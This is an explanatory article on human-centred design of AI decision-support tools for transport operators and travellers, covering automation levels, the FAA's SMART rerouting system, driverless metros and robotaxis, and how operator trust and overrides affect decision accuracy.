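# Human-centred design of AI tools for transport operators and travellers

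## Who makes decisions in transport, and what AI tools give them

Human-centred design of AI tools for transport means building forecasting, routing and advisory software around the people who use it, so that it improves their judgement and leaves them able to act on that judgement. Railways, airlines, air traffic services, ports and carmakers already use or are testing such software. It forecasts congestion, proposes routes, advises drivers and passengers, and warns of conflicts, in which two aircraft are about to come too close or two trains need the same track at the same time. This software is usually called a decision support tool. It supplies forecasts, alerts, options or a recommended action, and a person decides what to do with them.

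The person making a decision may be an operator, here meaning a trained person who runs transport as a job, or a traveller, a member of the public who drives, rides or plans a journey. How each can use advice depends a good deal on how long they have to look at it.

### The people and the time they have

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart in one block of airspace, or decides which aircraft uses a runway next. Conflicts usually show up some minutes ahead, and each instruction takes seconds to give. Other staff work much further ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes planning that starts years before a flight, and flow managers who match flights to available controllers up to seven days ahead. It also identifies the amount of traffic a controller can monitor as the main limit on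 how much a block of airspace can take, which is one reason air traffic services want tools that reduce controllers' workload.

An airline dispatcher plans a flight's route and fuel in the hours before departure, then follows the flight and proposes changes along the way. The pilot flies it and may have very little time to decide. According to Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a sudden shock, such as a lightning strike, disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, and a crew that can reach neither its destination nor its back-up airport takes 12 to 15 minutes to find another.

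A train dispatcher decides the order and routing of trains, typically a few minutes to an hour ahead. A signaller sets the points and signals to carry out the decision, often within a minute or two. On many North American lines, one person does both jobs. The Federal Railroad Administration's *National Train Dispatcher Safety Assessment 1987* (1990) lists what a train dispatcher needs to know: the condition of the trains, the tracks and the weather. It names the previous dispatcher on duty as one source of this information. Software built for the job could miss what that dispatcher passes on, because a remark made at shift handover may never reach a database.

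A vessel traffic operator watches ships near a port or in a narrow strait and warns or advises them by radio, while each ship's master stays in command. Large ships turn and stop slowly, so dangerous situations develop over minutes or tens of minutes. A car driver has a second or two to brake and perhaps a minute to choose an exit. A passenger picks a train days ahead, or decides on the platform whether to run for a different one, usually with only a phone and a departure board for information.

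### How a tool gets from data to a recommendation

Suppose an intercity train is six minutes late and approaching a stretch of single track that it shares with a local train. The tool starts with the timetable, position reports from sensors along the line, speed limits, the length of each train and perhaps a count of passengers.

The next step is to forecast when the train will arrive. The crudest method adds the present delay to the timetable, so an intercity running six minutes late and due at the single track at 10:08 is forecast to arrive at 10:14. A learned model can do better if late trains on this line tend to make up a minute, or to lose another in the rain. Engineers train such a model on records of past runs. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the process for supervised learning, in which the records include the correct answers.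 The algorithm runs past cases through the model, uses a cost function to measure how far each output is from the correct answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the gap. If the records show that late trains lose time in the rain, the parameters can come to reflect that pattern without anyone writing a rule for it.

Suppose the intercity is still forecast to reach the single track at 10:14 and needs three minutes to clear it. The local train will get there at 10:12 and needs five minutes. Both would be on the track at 10:14, so the tool searches for ways to resolve the conflict. Here there are only two. If the intercity goes first, the local waits five minutes, from 10:12 until 10:17. If the local goes first, the intercity waits three minutes, from 10:14 until 10:17.

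Which option is better depends on what someone has set the software to minimise. If the goal is to minimise train delay, the local should go first, because holding the intercity causes 3 minutes of delay and holding the local causes 5. If the goal is to minimise passengers' total delay, with 400 people on the intercity and 100 on the local, the tool recommends holding the local, because that causes 100 × 5 = 500 passenger-minutes of delay, while holding the intercity causes 400 × 3 = 1,200.

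The answer also depends heavily on the forecast. If the intercity arrives *x* minutes after the local (for any *x* up to five), holding the local adds 100(*x* + 3) passenger-minutes of delay and holding the intercity adds 400(5 − *x*). The two are equal when *x* is 3.4, so "hold the local" is the right advice only if the intercity arrives before 10:15:24, which is 84 seconds later than forecast. A train dispatcher who saw only the recommendation could not tell how small that margin is.

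A person can compare two train orders by hand, but ten trains bound for the same track can go in 3,628,800 different orders, and a real network has many junctions. A mathematical optimiser searches through possible plans for the one that best meets a goal, such as the fewest passenger-minutes, within a list of constraints, such as one train at a time on the single track. It discards whole groups of plans once it can show that none of them beats the best one found so far. Given enough time, this kind of optimiser can prove that its plan is the best available, but only for the goal and constraints that somebody entered, and a control room may not have the time.

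Learned models can also choose actions. In reinforcement learning, a software agent practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties based on the results of its actions. Most of the computing happens beforehand, so the agent answers quickly in use, but normally without a proof. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that traditional rail traffic systems rely heavily on optimisers and related methods. Interest in learning is growing, however, and researchers train groups of agents in a rail simulator called Flatland. The German railway's dispatching assistant is an attempt to make rerouting better and faster. A designer can combine the two approaches, using a learned model for the forecast and an optimiser for the search.

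Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are learned models whose basic training task is to predict the next word in a text. They could read the notes from the last shift, or turn "hold the local" into a polite sentence for the driver. They could also produce fluent falsehoods, and predicting words does not by itself include checking that the track is free. Kirwan states that European law currently rules these models out for safety-critical systems. That looks too strong, because EASA's plan for AI in aviation covers large language models, and EASA (2026) listed them as a topic for its AI conference that September.

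### Four stages and six categories

Tools that compute their output in the same way can still take on different amounts of the job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to describe this. It splits a task into four stages that mirror how a person handles information: gathering it, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. For the late train, gathering means collecting the position reports, and analysing them yields the 10:14 forecast and the conflict. Choosing means picking the local train as the one to hold, and carrying that out means setting the signal to red.

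Software can take over each stage to a different degree. One railway might automate the forecast and leave every choice to the train dispatcher, while another might let the software set the signals once the dispatcher has chosen. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A dispatcher who no longer works out arrival times now has to judge whether the computed ones are accurate.

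An older scale, which Thomas Sheridan helped to develop, ran from 1 (the computer offers no help) to 10 (the computer decides everything and ignores the human). *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by an expert panel of the US National Research Council, applied that scale to choosing an action and added separate scales for handling information and carrying out the action. Steps 5 and 6 on the old scale matter a great deal in practice. At step 5, called management by consent, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step 6, called management by exception, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a set time.

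The panel also proposed that the more uncertain and risky an action's consequences are, the less of the choice should be left to the machine. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller is predictable, so software can safely do more of it. Sending an instruction to an aircraft is less predictable because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong. A tool that only provides information can still influence a decision. The panel counted filtering as information automation, and a display that hides aircraft its software rates as irrelevant also keeps the controller from considering them.

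EASA built its own classification on the four stages. It has six categories, and it applies only to systems that contain a machine-learning model.

| Category | What the system does | Authority left to the person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A neural network estimates how fast an aircraft will climb or descend, to improve the forecast of its path |
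| 1B, human assistance | Helps the person choose | Full | Software picks a radio frequency out of a controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions, and may decide, under the person's direction | Full | Boeing's experimental system taxis an airliner along a route that the crew has confirmed |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the person as things change | Partial | "Proxima", an imaginary co-pilot for an airliner with one human pilot |
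| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the person can override it when safety requires | Limited, upon an alert | One supervisor watches a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | A cargo drone (hypothetical) flies its whole trip with no one able to intervene |

EASA uses "augmentation" narrowly, to mean giving people information but not advice. The agency also had few uses to list under Levels 2 and 3 when it drew them up. In 2024 most of the uses that industry proposed were at Level 1, and EASA invented Proxima because it could find no compelling Level 2 case outside research. In June 2026 EASA published a draft extending the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or absent altogether.

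Real designs do not always fit neatly into one category. Boeing's taxiing system reads the controller's clearance back over the radio without asking the pilot first, which gives it a small amount of authority, a feature of 2B. The general rule in EASA's paper is to choose the higher category in case of doubt, but the paper defends 2A for the Boeing system because one or two features from a higher level should not raise the whole system's category. These two instructions are in tension, and EASA expects to settle such cases in discussion with each applicant.

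Kirwan describes two prototypes from HAIKU, a European research project, that raise the same difficulty. One, COMBI, helps a crew that has to divert. It offers up to three airports in less than a minute, and the pilots can question the selection before they choose. A crew working alone takes 12 to 15 minutes, but the comparison slightly overstates the time saved because the pilots still need to read and question COMBI's list. Kirwan rates COMBI 2A/2B because pilots and software negotiate. Under EASA's table, it could equally be 1B, because it narrows the options while the crew chooses and acts.

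The other prototype proposes the order of landings and take-offs at an airport with one runway, and revises it if, for example, an arriving aircraft is flying faster than expected. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the new order takes effect. Kirwan rates this 2A, the category in which the person keeps full authority. But EASA defines authority as the ability to decide without the other party's approval, and if the controller is busy with something else, the new order takes effect without their approval. On the older ten-step scale, this is step 6. The EASA category does not show what happens if nobody responds, so it is worth checking this for any tool.

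### Where "human-centred" comes from

In aviation the term goes back to Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) argues that pilots must stay in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight, and that they can only command a system if they are involved in what it does and informed about it. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) extends the argument to air traffic management. The evidence came from many incidents and a few serious accidents in highly automated aircraft.

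Two years later, the National Research Council turned the idea into a working rule that designers should automate to make up for human weaknesses and exploit human strengths. The panel said that controllers are weak at noticing rare events, projecting flight paths in space and time, and holding things in memory, and that they tend to see what they expect to see. It said they are good at solving unfamiliar problems and negotiating with other people, provided that the information in front of them is accurate and stays on view. The panel wanted tools to be developed with users, tested with people in simulators, introduced gradually, and monitored closely afterwards. It rejected the argument that a tool should go into service simply because it exists.

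Outside aviation, the general standard for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, published in 2010 to replace a 1999 standard. It covers all interactive systems. Under it, designers study the users and their setting, specify what those users need, produce a design, test it against those needs, and repeat as necessary. Neither the standard nor Billings's principle specifies how many operators a railway or an air traffic service should employ. The National Research Council acknowledged that some of the public associate automation with job losses, but treated the matter as outside its focus.

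## What separates augmenting a person from displacing one

A tool augments a person when it improves a judgement that the person still forms and can act on. Whether a particular design leaves room for that judgement comes down to three tests:

1. Does the person form a judgement of their own?
2. Can they act on it in time?
3. Do they have the information to do so?

This sense of "augment" is broader than EASA's, which covers only giving people information. A tool that recommends or even carries out an action can still augment someone.

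In the example of the late intercity train, the tool recommends holding the local. That is right only if the intercity arrives less than 84 seconds later than forecast. Suppose the dispatcher has just heard from the intercity's driver about a sticking door, and expects the train to lose two more minutes at its next stop. The recommendation is now wrong, because holding the local would cause 700 passenger-minutes of delay and holding the intercity would cause 400. The dispatcher can prevent the extra 300 only if the screen shows the forecast and the 84-second margin, not just "hold the local" and a button to accept it. The recommendation must also appear before the signaller sets the route, with enough time for the dispatcher to act, and ten seconds before the signals change is too late. The software's calculations are the same whether or not these conditions are met, so the tests apply to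 a tool in its working setting and not to the software alone.

The time test requires that a person can notice the message, work out what to do and do it before the decision takes effect. The judgement test is harder to check from outside, because a dispatcher who accepts every recommendation may have examined each one and found it right, or may be accepting them out of habit, and the log looks the same either way. One way to find out is to include some wrong recommendations in a simulator session and count how many the dispatcher accepts.

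A tool can pass all three tests and still make decisions worse, for instance by drawing attention to the wrong trains. Finding out whether it improves the person's judgement takes separate evidence about results.

### Losing the judgement and losing the job

People who worry that AI will displace operators may mean that it will replace operators' judgement or eliminate their jobs, and either can happen without the other.

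Suppose an airline dispatcher plans 40 flights in an eight-hour shift, spending 12 minutes on each, and a new tool halves that time. The airline could keep all its dispatchers and let them check each plan more carefully, or keep half of them and give each one 80 flights. The second option would cut half the jobs, though the remaining dispatchers would still choose every route. But the cuts could undermine their judgement when a storm closes a large airport, because each dispatcher would have twice as many flights to replan at once. They may then have too little time to assess each route, even if the tool leaves them enough on a quiet day.

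People can also stay employed but lose the decisions they used to make. The Paris metro finished converting its line 1 to driverless trains in 2012, and the operator moved the line's drivers to other posts. Nobody on board now decides when to brake. A worker could even keep the same desk and salary while doing little except approving what the software proposes.

US officials have mostly addressed jobs. "We do not replace humans in how we manage the airspace," transport secretary Sean Duffy told CBS News, Quartz (2026) reported. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, plans to hire more controllers. Its hiring plan lists AI tools for managing the airspace before the day of departure alongside measures to recruit and train controllers faster. This is some evidence that the agency does not expect to need fewer controllers soon,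 but it does not show how much of their thinking, or their managers' thinking, the software will take over.

### One dispatcher choosing a route

Flyways, a route-planning tool at Alaska Airlines, looks like a fairly clear case of augmentation. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, describes dispatchers near Seattle who work with up to five screens of traffic, weather and wind data. Flyways combines the data, forecasts conditions along the route and suggests options. The dispatcher can try out alternatives before picking one. Alaska, which operates about 1,500 flights a day, became the first airline to use the tool in 2021, after working on it with the startup Air Space Intelligence, which has since expanded to Delta and United.

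Dispatchers usually have plenty of time, because most planning takes place before departure, and they have the raw data as well as the tool's suggestion. It is less certain that they form their own judgement. Bret Peyton, who runs the airline's operations control, told Rose that dispatchers were sceptical at first and came round once they saw results. But this is a manager's account, and it doesn't show how often dispatchers reject a suggestion. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads Air Space Intelligence, says that many users had spent 10 or 20 years making decisions from static displays. They can compare a suggestion with what they would have done themselves. A dispatcher who has always planned flights with the tool may find that harder, which is part of the wider problem of lost skill.

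Rose reports that Alaska credits Flyways with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year, along with tens of thousands of flying hours. These figures are hard to reconcile. The FAA's figures for a related tool, below, work out at 80 gallons for every ten minutes saved, so a million gallons would correspond to about 2,100 hours. The airline's hours could be a running total since 2021, or some of the time could come from changes that save little fuel, such as flying faster. A million gallons is also less than two gallons per flight across all the airline's flights. That saving is still worth having, but measuring it requires a very good estimate of which routes the dispatchers would have picked on their own.

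### A plan that passes through many hands

The FAA announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), dated 22 June, that it had chosen Air Space Intelligence for a much larger job, supplying two systems under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. Flow Management Data and Services is to become the technical backbone of the FAA's national command centre, where managers will use it to balance traffic against capacity. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) uses the same data to predict where too many flights will need the same airspace or runway, and proposes changes to routes and departure times before the aircraft leave. Duffy has said that the software would flag clashes up to 45 days ahead and suggest moving individual flights by a few minutes.

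The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that leaves the job of keeping aircraft apart to controllers. A project participant quoted in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) said it was not focused on "safety critical functions". That may understate the risk, because a planning tool can affect safety indirectly by changing how much traffic each controller has to handle.

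The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at three airports around Washington, and on 10 November extended it to all 22 centres that control traffic between airports. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, and Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describe the same process for issuing recommendations. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington review the results and send recommendations to the command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers there decide whether to act.

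The results of the three tests differ from person to person along this chain. The specialists in Washington have the data and, for most planning, hours or days to consider it. A local manager should usually have enough time too, and may know things that the data leave out. Suppose a reroute would send ten extra aircraft through a block of airspace where a trainee is working that afternoon. A staffing figure might count the trainee as a fully qualified controller. The manager can catch this, but must know what the recommendation assumes about staffing and be willing to refuse a reroute that two other offices have already approved.

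Controllers are further from the decision. They still judge how to keep aircraft apart, but the reroute determines how many aircraft they handle. It is also unclear whether they can refuse a reroute. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that local controllers decide whether to accept a suggestion, while Ryan and Pope both report that managers do. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, how much weight staff should give to the software's advice, and whether the FAA records what they do with it. The letter also said that, according to several sources, frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. If so, those staff had little chance to find out what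 the forecasts are based on, and SMART looks weakest on the information test. Pope and Ryan both note that the FAA's November announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

In April Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, called new technology a "force multiplier" that would leave controllers more time for critical work, according to Alabama Public Radio's *'We can do better,' FAA head says* (2026). By November the union was complaining that the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or introduction, according to BigGo Finance. These positions are compatible, and the National Research Council panel had also wanted users involved.

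Airlines also complained that, days before the tool's launch, they could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The heads of Delta and American have nonetheless backed the tool.

The FAA's evidence of benefit is limited so far. The agency reports that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, or three to four a day. Each flight saved an average of about ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, for a total of about 30 hours of flying time. The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation, which would have ended on 20 December, would come before national use, but the FAA expanded the system after 50 days.

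Suppose none of those 180 reroutes caused any trouble. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*, which here is 3/180, or one in 60. If SMART went on to reroute 120 flights a day nationwide, the Washington record would be compatible with two troublesome reroutes a day. The trouble might be no more than an overloaded controller or a longer delay, but the FAA's published savings cover only time and fuel, so an overloaded controller would not show up in them.

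On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. The agency blamed ageing equipment and ruled out the new tool, as Ryan reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic system had caused a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). So the outage is no evidence against SMART, but it does make one of the lawmakers' October questions, about how SMART performs when other systems fail, look less theoretical.

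*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Don Beyer, a sceptical congressman from Virginia, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had relieved some of his worries. But House Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the programme. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they were still asking the FAA for details of testing, training and oversight in late November.

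### Acting unless someone objects

A harder case is the prototype that orders landings and take-offs on a single runway and puts each new order into effect unless the controller vetoes it. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* presents the project as an assistant for remote towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras instead of a window.

In Kirwan's example, a KLM aircraft is waiting to take off before a British Airways flight lands. The British Airways flight is faster than expected, which makes the gap too small, so the software moves the arrival ahead of the departure. If the controller asks, the software shows this reason, which gives the controller the information to judge the change.

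The controller may not see a change before the veto period ends. Kirwan says only that the period is short. If it were 15 seconds, a controller who spent 20 seconds talking to a pilot would return to find a new order that nobody had judged. Requiring approval for every change would prevent this, but while the controller was busy, the screen would go on showing an order that no longer fitted the traffic. As a compromise, a designer could let the software reorder aircraft that are still ten minutes away and require approval for any change to the next two aircraft.

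Kirwan places this prototype in EASA's category 2A (cooperation) and sees the boundary between that category and 2B (collaboration) as the likely point at which AI stops being just more automation. Under EASA's definitions, a cooperating system helps users pursue their own goal, follows a division of tasks fixed in advance, and keeps users informed about what it does. A collaborating system works with the user towards a shared goal, shares an understanding of the situation, and can change the strategy and the division of tasks as events unfold. In 2025, Kirwan knew of no AI system in civil aviation that did this.

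Changing the division of tasks mid-flight makes the information test harder to pass. Suppose the software takes over the radio while the pilots deal with an engine failure, and hands it back when their workload drops. If the pilots miss the handover, nobody answers the air traffic controller. With a fixed division, they would know without checking who handles the radio.

Whether a tool works to a fixed division of tasks or collaborates with its users does not determine whether it augments or displaces them. The runway prototype has a fixed division of tasks but can still put a new order into effect without anyone seeing it. COMBI, the diversion assistant, negotiates as a collaborating system would, but the crew picks the airport.

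### The argument for keeping people in the decision

The usual safety argument for augmentation has four premises:

1. Tools meet situations that their designers did not foresee.
2. Trained people can handle these situations.
3. People who are kept in the decision will do so in time.
4. The errors they prevent outnumber the errors they add.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about errors. If that claim is true of a particular control room, there is a safety case for keeping people there, whatever the explanation. The other premises only explain why one might expect people to help before anyone has counted errors, so they cannot support the argument if the claim is false. There are also reasons for keeping people that do not depend on counting errors, such as Billings's point about responsibility.

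Few people doubt that tools meet unforeseen situations in open skies or on open roads. A very long record without a failure of this kind, in all the conditions the tool will face, would refute the premise. By the rule of thumb above, showing that such failures occur on fewer than one flight in ten million takes 30 million flights without one. The FAA handles about 45,000 flights a day, so that is nearly two years of all its traffic. The premise could also be false in an environment so tightly controlled that almost nothing unforeseen can happen.

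A National Research Council panel rated controllers as good at solving unfamiliar problems, which gives some support to the claim that trained people can cope. A sudden shock can still disrupt a pilot's thinking, but a tool can sometimes help the pilot cope. Kirwan describes a cockpit assistant called FOCUS for the first seconds after such a shock. It detects the shock from the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin. It then tracks the pilot's eyes, compares where they are looking with what the emergency procedure requires, and highlights the right instrument. The pilot flies the aircraft throughout and can switch the help off. Airline pilots tried FOCUS in two simulations of a lightning strike, and Kirwan reports that it helped them regain control quickly.

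Researchers could refute this claim by showing that trained crews do no better than the tool's own fallback when they face faults they have never met. The fallback differs a great deal between kinds of transport. A metro train that detects something odd can usually stop, and a person has to be quite good to improve on that. An airliner has to keep flying, so its software needs a much better fallback to do without a pilot.

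The premise that people can act in time is the easiest to test, because response times are measurable. It fails wherever people typically need longer than the situation allows, and it can fail gradually if they lose the skill through lack of practice. It is much easier to satisfy in planning, where a manager may have an hour to consider a reroute, than in control, where a tower controller may have only a few seconds to veto an action.

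Finally, people add errors as well as prevent them, because they override good advice, mishear, mistype and hesitate. The best evidence against the claim about errors would be a comparison on the same traffic in which the tool did better alone than with a person involved. The result depends partly on how often the tool is wrong, since a tool that is rarely wrong gives people few errors to correct and many chances to interfere. Checking this on a live system requires a record of each recommendation and what the person did with it, plus a reasonable estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The lawmakers' question about whether the FAA tracks accepted and overridden recommendations is important because, without such records, nobody can tell whether the people in SMART's chain are preventing errors or adding them.

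### The case for handing the decision over

Kobe opened a driverless metro line in 1981, and Lille followed in 1983. By 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities. Software on these lines controls speed, braking and the distance between trains without getting tired or distracted, and no staff are needed on board. In 2006 a metro train in Valencia with a driver at the controls took a bend at about twice the speed limit and derailed, killing 43 people. Automatic speed protection could have slowed that train with the driver still aboard, so the accident supports automating speed control more than it supports removing the driver.

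Metros also get much of their safety from the environment. Operators fence off the track or put it in a tunnel, often fit doors along the platform edge, and run every train under one control system. The premise about unforeseen situations may still hold elsewhere, but on a metro they are rare enough that a driver has few chances to help. One did occur in June 2019, when a driverless train in Yokohama set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A driver would probably have noticed and had a few seconds to brake.

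Robotaxis are a stronger challenge, because city streets have cyclists, roadworks and children on them. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

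If that is right, it bears directly on the central argument for augmentation. An alert driver may well handle some unforeseen situations on city streets better than the software does. But ordinary lapses, such as looking at a phone or driving drunk, are so much more common that they outweigh this advantage. Anyone who insists on a human driver to avoid some of the 18 crashes must also accept the other 82. A human supervisor in the driver's seat would help only if that person prevented some of the 18 without causing others.

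This argument is serious and probably correct for many car journeys, but it applies less widely than it first appears to. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends a good deal on which human drivers count as comparable. The analysis compares the software with members of the public, some of them drunk or exhausted, and not with trained and rested operators. It also does not compare the software with drivers whose cars have the best available warnings and emergency braking, which is what augmentation would mean here. The record is also too short to show much about deaths. American drivers have somewhat more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at that rate one would expect only about three fatal crashes over this distance.

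On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued to serve city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

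The incident caused no injuries, so it doesn't change the 82% figure. But most human drivers would understand a police car blocking the road, and software sometimes fails in situations like this that people handle easily. Cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistake in the same place, as several did here, whereas the drivers behind a person who misreads a closure may read it correctly. An average over past miles is a poor guide to how bad a shared mistake could be on a day when conditions change everywhere at once.

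The pause also shows how human judgement moved from the driver to regulators and Waymo's managers, who decided to keep the software off freeways for now. They had plenty of information and days to consider a decision that covered the whole fleet. This arrangement works if the early failures are mild enough to learn from, as these apparently were.

Air traffic control has less room for such learning, since aircraft in flight cannot stop while someone reviews the software. Mistakes in planning are much less serious. If a local manager wrongly refuses one of SMART's reroutes, the flight keeps its old route and, by the FAA's figures, takes about ten minutes longer and burns about 80 gallons more fuel. Because that loss is small, the manager does not have to be right very often to be worth keeping in the decision.

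## When operators trust a tool, and when they should

Keeping people involved in a decision reduces errors only if they overrule the tool at the right times. Much of the research on how operators decide when to do this is about trust, which is easy to confuse with use of the tool.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a tool expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it fails. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person follows, checks, changes or rejects the tool's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the tool shape trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and circumstances affect whether they do it. Acceptance means being willing to have the tool as part of the job, so a controller can accept a tool and still often reject its advice.

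Suppose a train dispatcher thinks a tool forecasts arrivals badly in the rain. On a wet evening with ten late trains, the dispatcher relies on its recommendations without trusting them, because there is no time to work out anything better. On a quiet, dry morning, the same dispatcher trusts the tool but doesn't rely on it to settle a simple conflict, because opening it would take longer than deciding by hand. If the railway proposed to scrap the tool, the dispatcher might object because it also saves an hour of typing, which is unrelated to the quality of its advice.

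Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid whose errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew well than in one they didn't. In the familiar city, drivers had a better alternative in their own knowledge of the streets, though the errors were no reason to think the aid worse there.

Operators often accept a tool only on certain conditions. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* describes a digital assistant with three modes: informing the controller, management by consent and management by exception. In workshops, expert controllers set limits on what the assistant may take over, when it may switch modes and how far ahead it must show its plans. These limits are useful to a designer, but they don't show how often controllers would follow the assistant's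 advice. IFATCA (2026), the international federation of controllers' associations, argues that trust can't be prescribed and has to be earned. An employer can make staff rely on a tool by ordering them to follow it, but this may not change how much they trust it.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They give examples of operators trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and let the ship drift off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

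Designers can also raise trust without improving the tool. Lee and See cite one study in which pilots were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, and another in which more realistic images increased both trust in a target-finding aid and reliance on it. A railway could probably increase its dispatchers' trust in a forecast, without making it more accurate, by showing it on an attractive map of the line.

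Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the tool is in the situation at hand. Suppose a dispatcher's tool gives the right advice 98% of the time on dry days and 80% of the time on wet ones, and one day in six is wet. On average, it is right 95% of the time. A dispatcher who always treats it as 95% reliable trusts it slightly too little on dry days and far too much on wet ones. This dispatcher's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust follows changes in the tool's performance over time, or differences between its functions. A dispatcher might, for example, have good reason to trust a tool's arrival forecasts more than its passenger counts.

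### When overruling a tool helps

Trust affects safety mainly through the decisions it leads to, and simple arithmetic shows which decisions help. Suppose a tool's advice is right with probability *p*. The operator accepts right advice with probability *r* and rejects wrong advice with probability *w*. After rejecting advice, whether right or wrong, the operator finds a right answer with probability *h*.

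The operator and the tool together can reach a right decision in three ways. The operator can accept right advice (probability *pr*), reject right advice but find another right answer (*p*(1 − *r*)*h*), or reject wrong advice and correct it ((1 − *p*)*wh*). The tool alone is right with probability *p*. Subtracting *p* from the sum of the other three terms shows that having the operator there helps only if

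(1 − *p*)*wh* > *p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*).

The left side is the share of decisions in which the operator corrects the tool, and the right side is the share in which the operator replaces the tool's good advice with a worse decision.

In this example, a tool is right 95% of the time. Its operator catches 40% of its errors (*w* = 0.4) and finds a right answer after 80% of rejections (*h* = 0.8). The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 wrong.

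| | Operator accepts 98% of right advice | Operator accepts 90% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 19 | 95 |
| Right advice spoiled | 3.8 | 19 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong advice corrected | 16 | 16 |
| Right decisions in total | 962.2 (96.2%) | 947 (94.7%) |

The operator catches the same number of errors in both cases, but the pair does better than the tool alone in one and worse in the other. The pair and the tool break even at *r* = 91.6%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that tests of people who work with AI measure both how well they catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

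Rearranging the inequality shows how well the operator must be able to tell good advice from bad:

*w*/(1 − *r*) > *p*(1 − *h*)/((1 − *p*)*h*).

With these numbers the right side is 4.75, so the operator must be at least 4.75 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. For the operator who accepts 98% of right advice, the ratio is 20. For the one who accepts 90%, it is only 4. The second operator would do better to accept everything, but that would only raise the pair's accuracy to the tool's own 95%. To beat the tool, an operator must be able to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and trusting the tool more or less does not provide that ability.

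A better tool is harder for an operator to improve on. If the tool is right 99% of the time and nothing else changes, the operator has to be almost 25 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. The operator who improved on the 95% tool would now lower the result slightly, to 98.9%. This is a strong argument for letting the tool decide once it is good enough, and Lee and See recommend giving automation final authority in some time-critical decisions.

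But a more accurate tool is not always the better choice if an operator stays involved. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable tool might do better overall because people understand it. Suppose a simple tool is right 93% of the time, and the operator catches 80% of its errors because they are easy to recognise. If the operator also accepts 98% of its right advice, the operator and tool together are right 97.1% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the same operator with the 95% tool.

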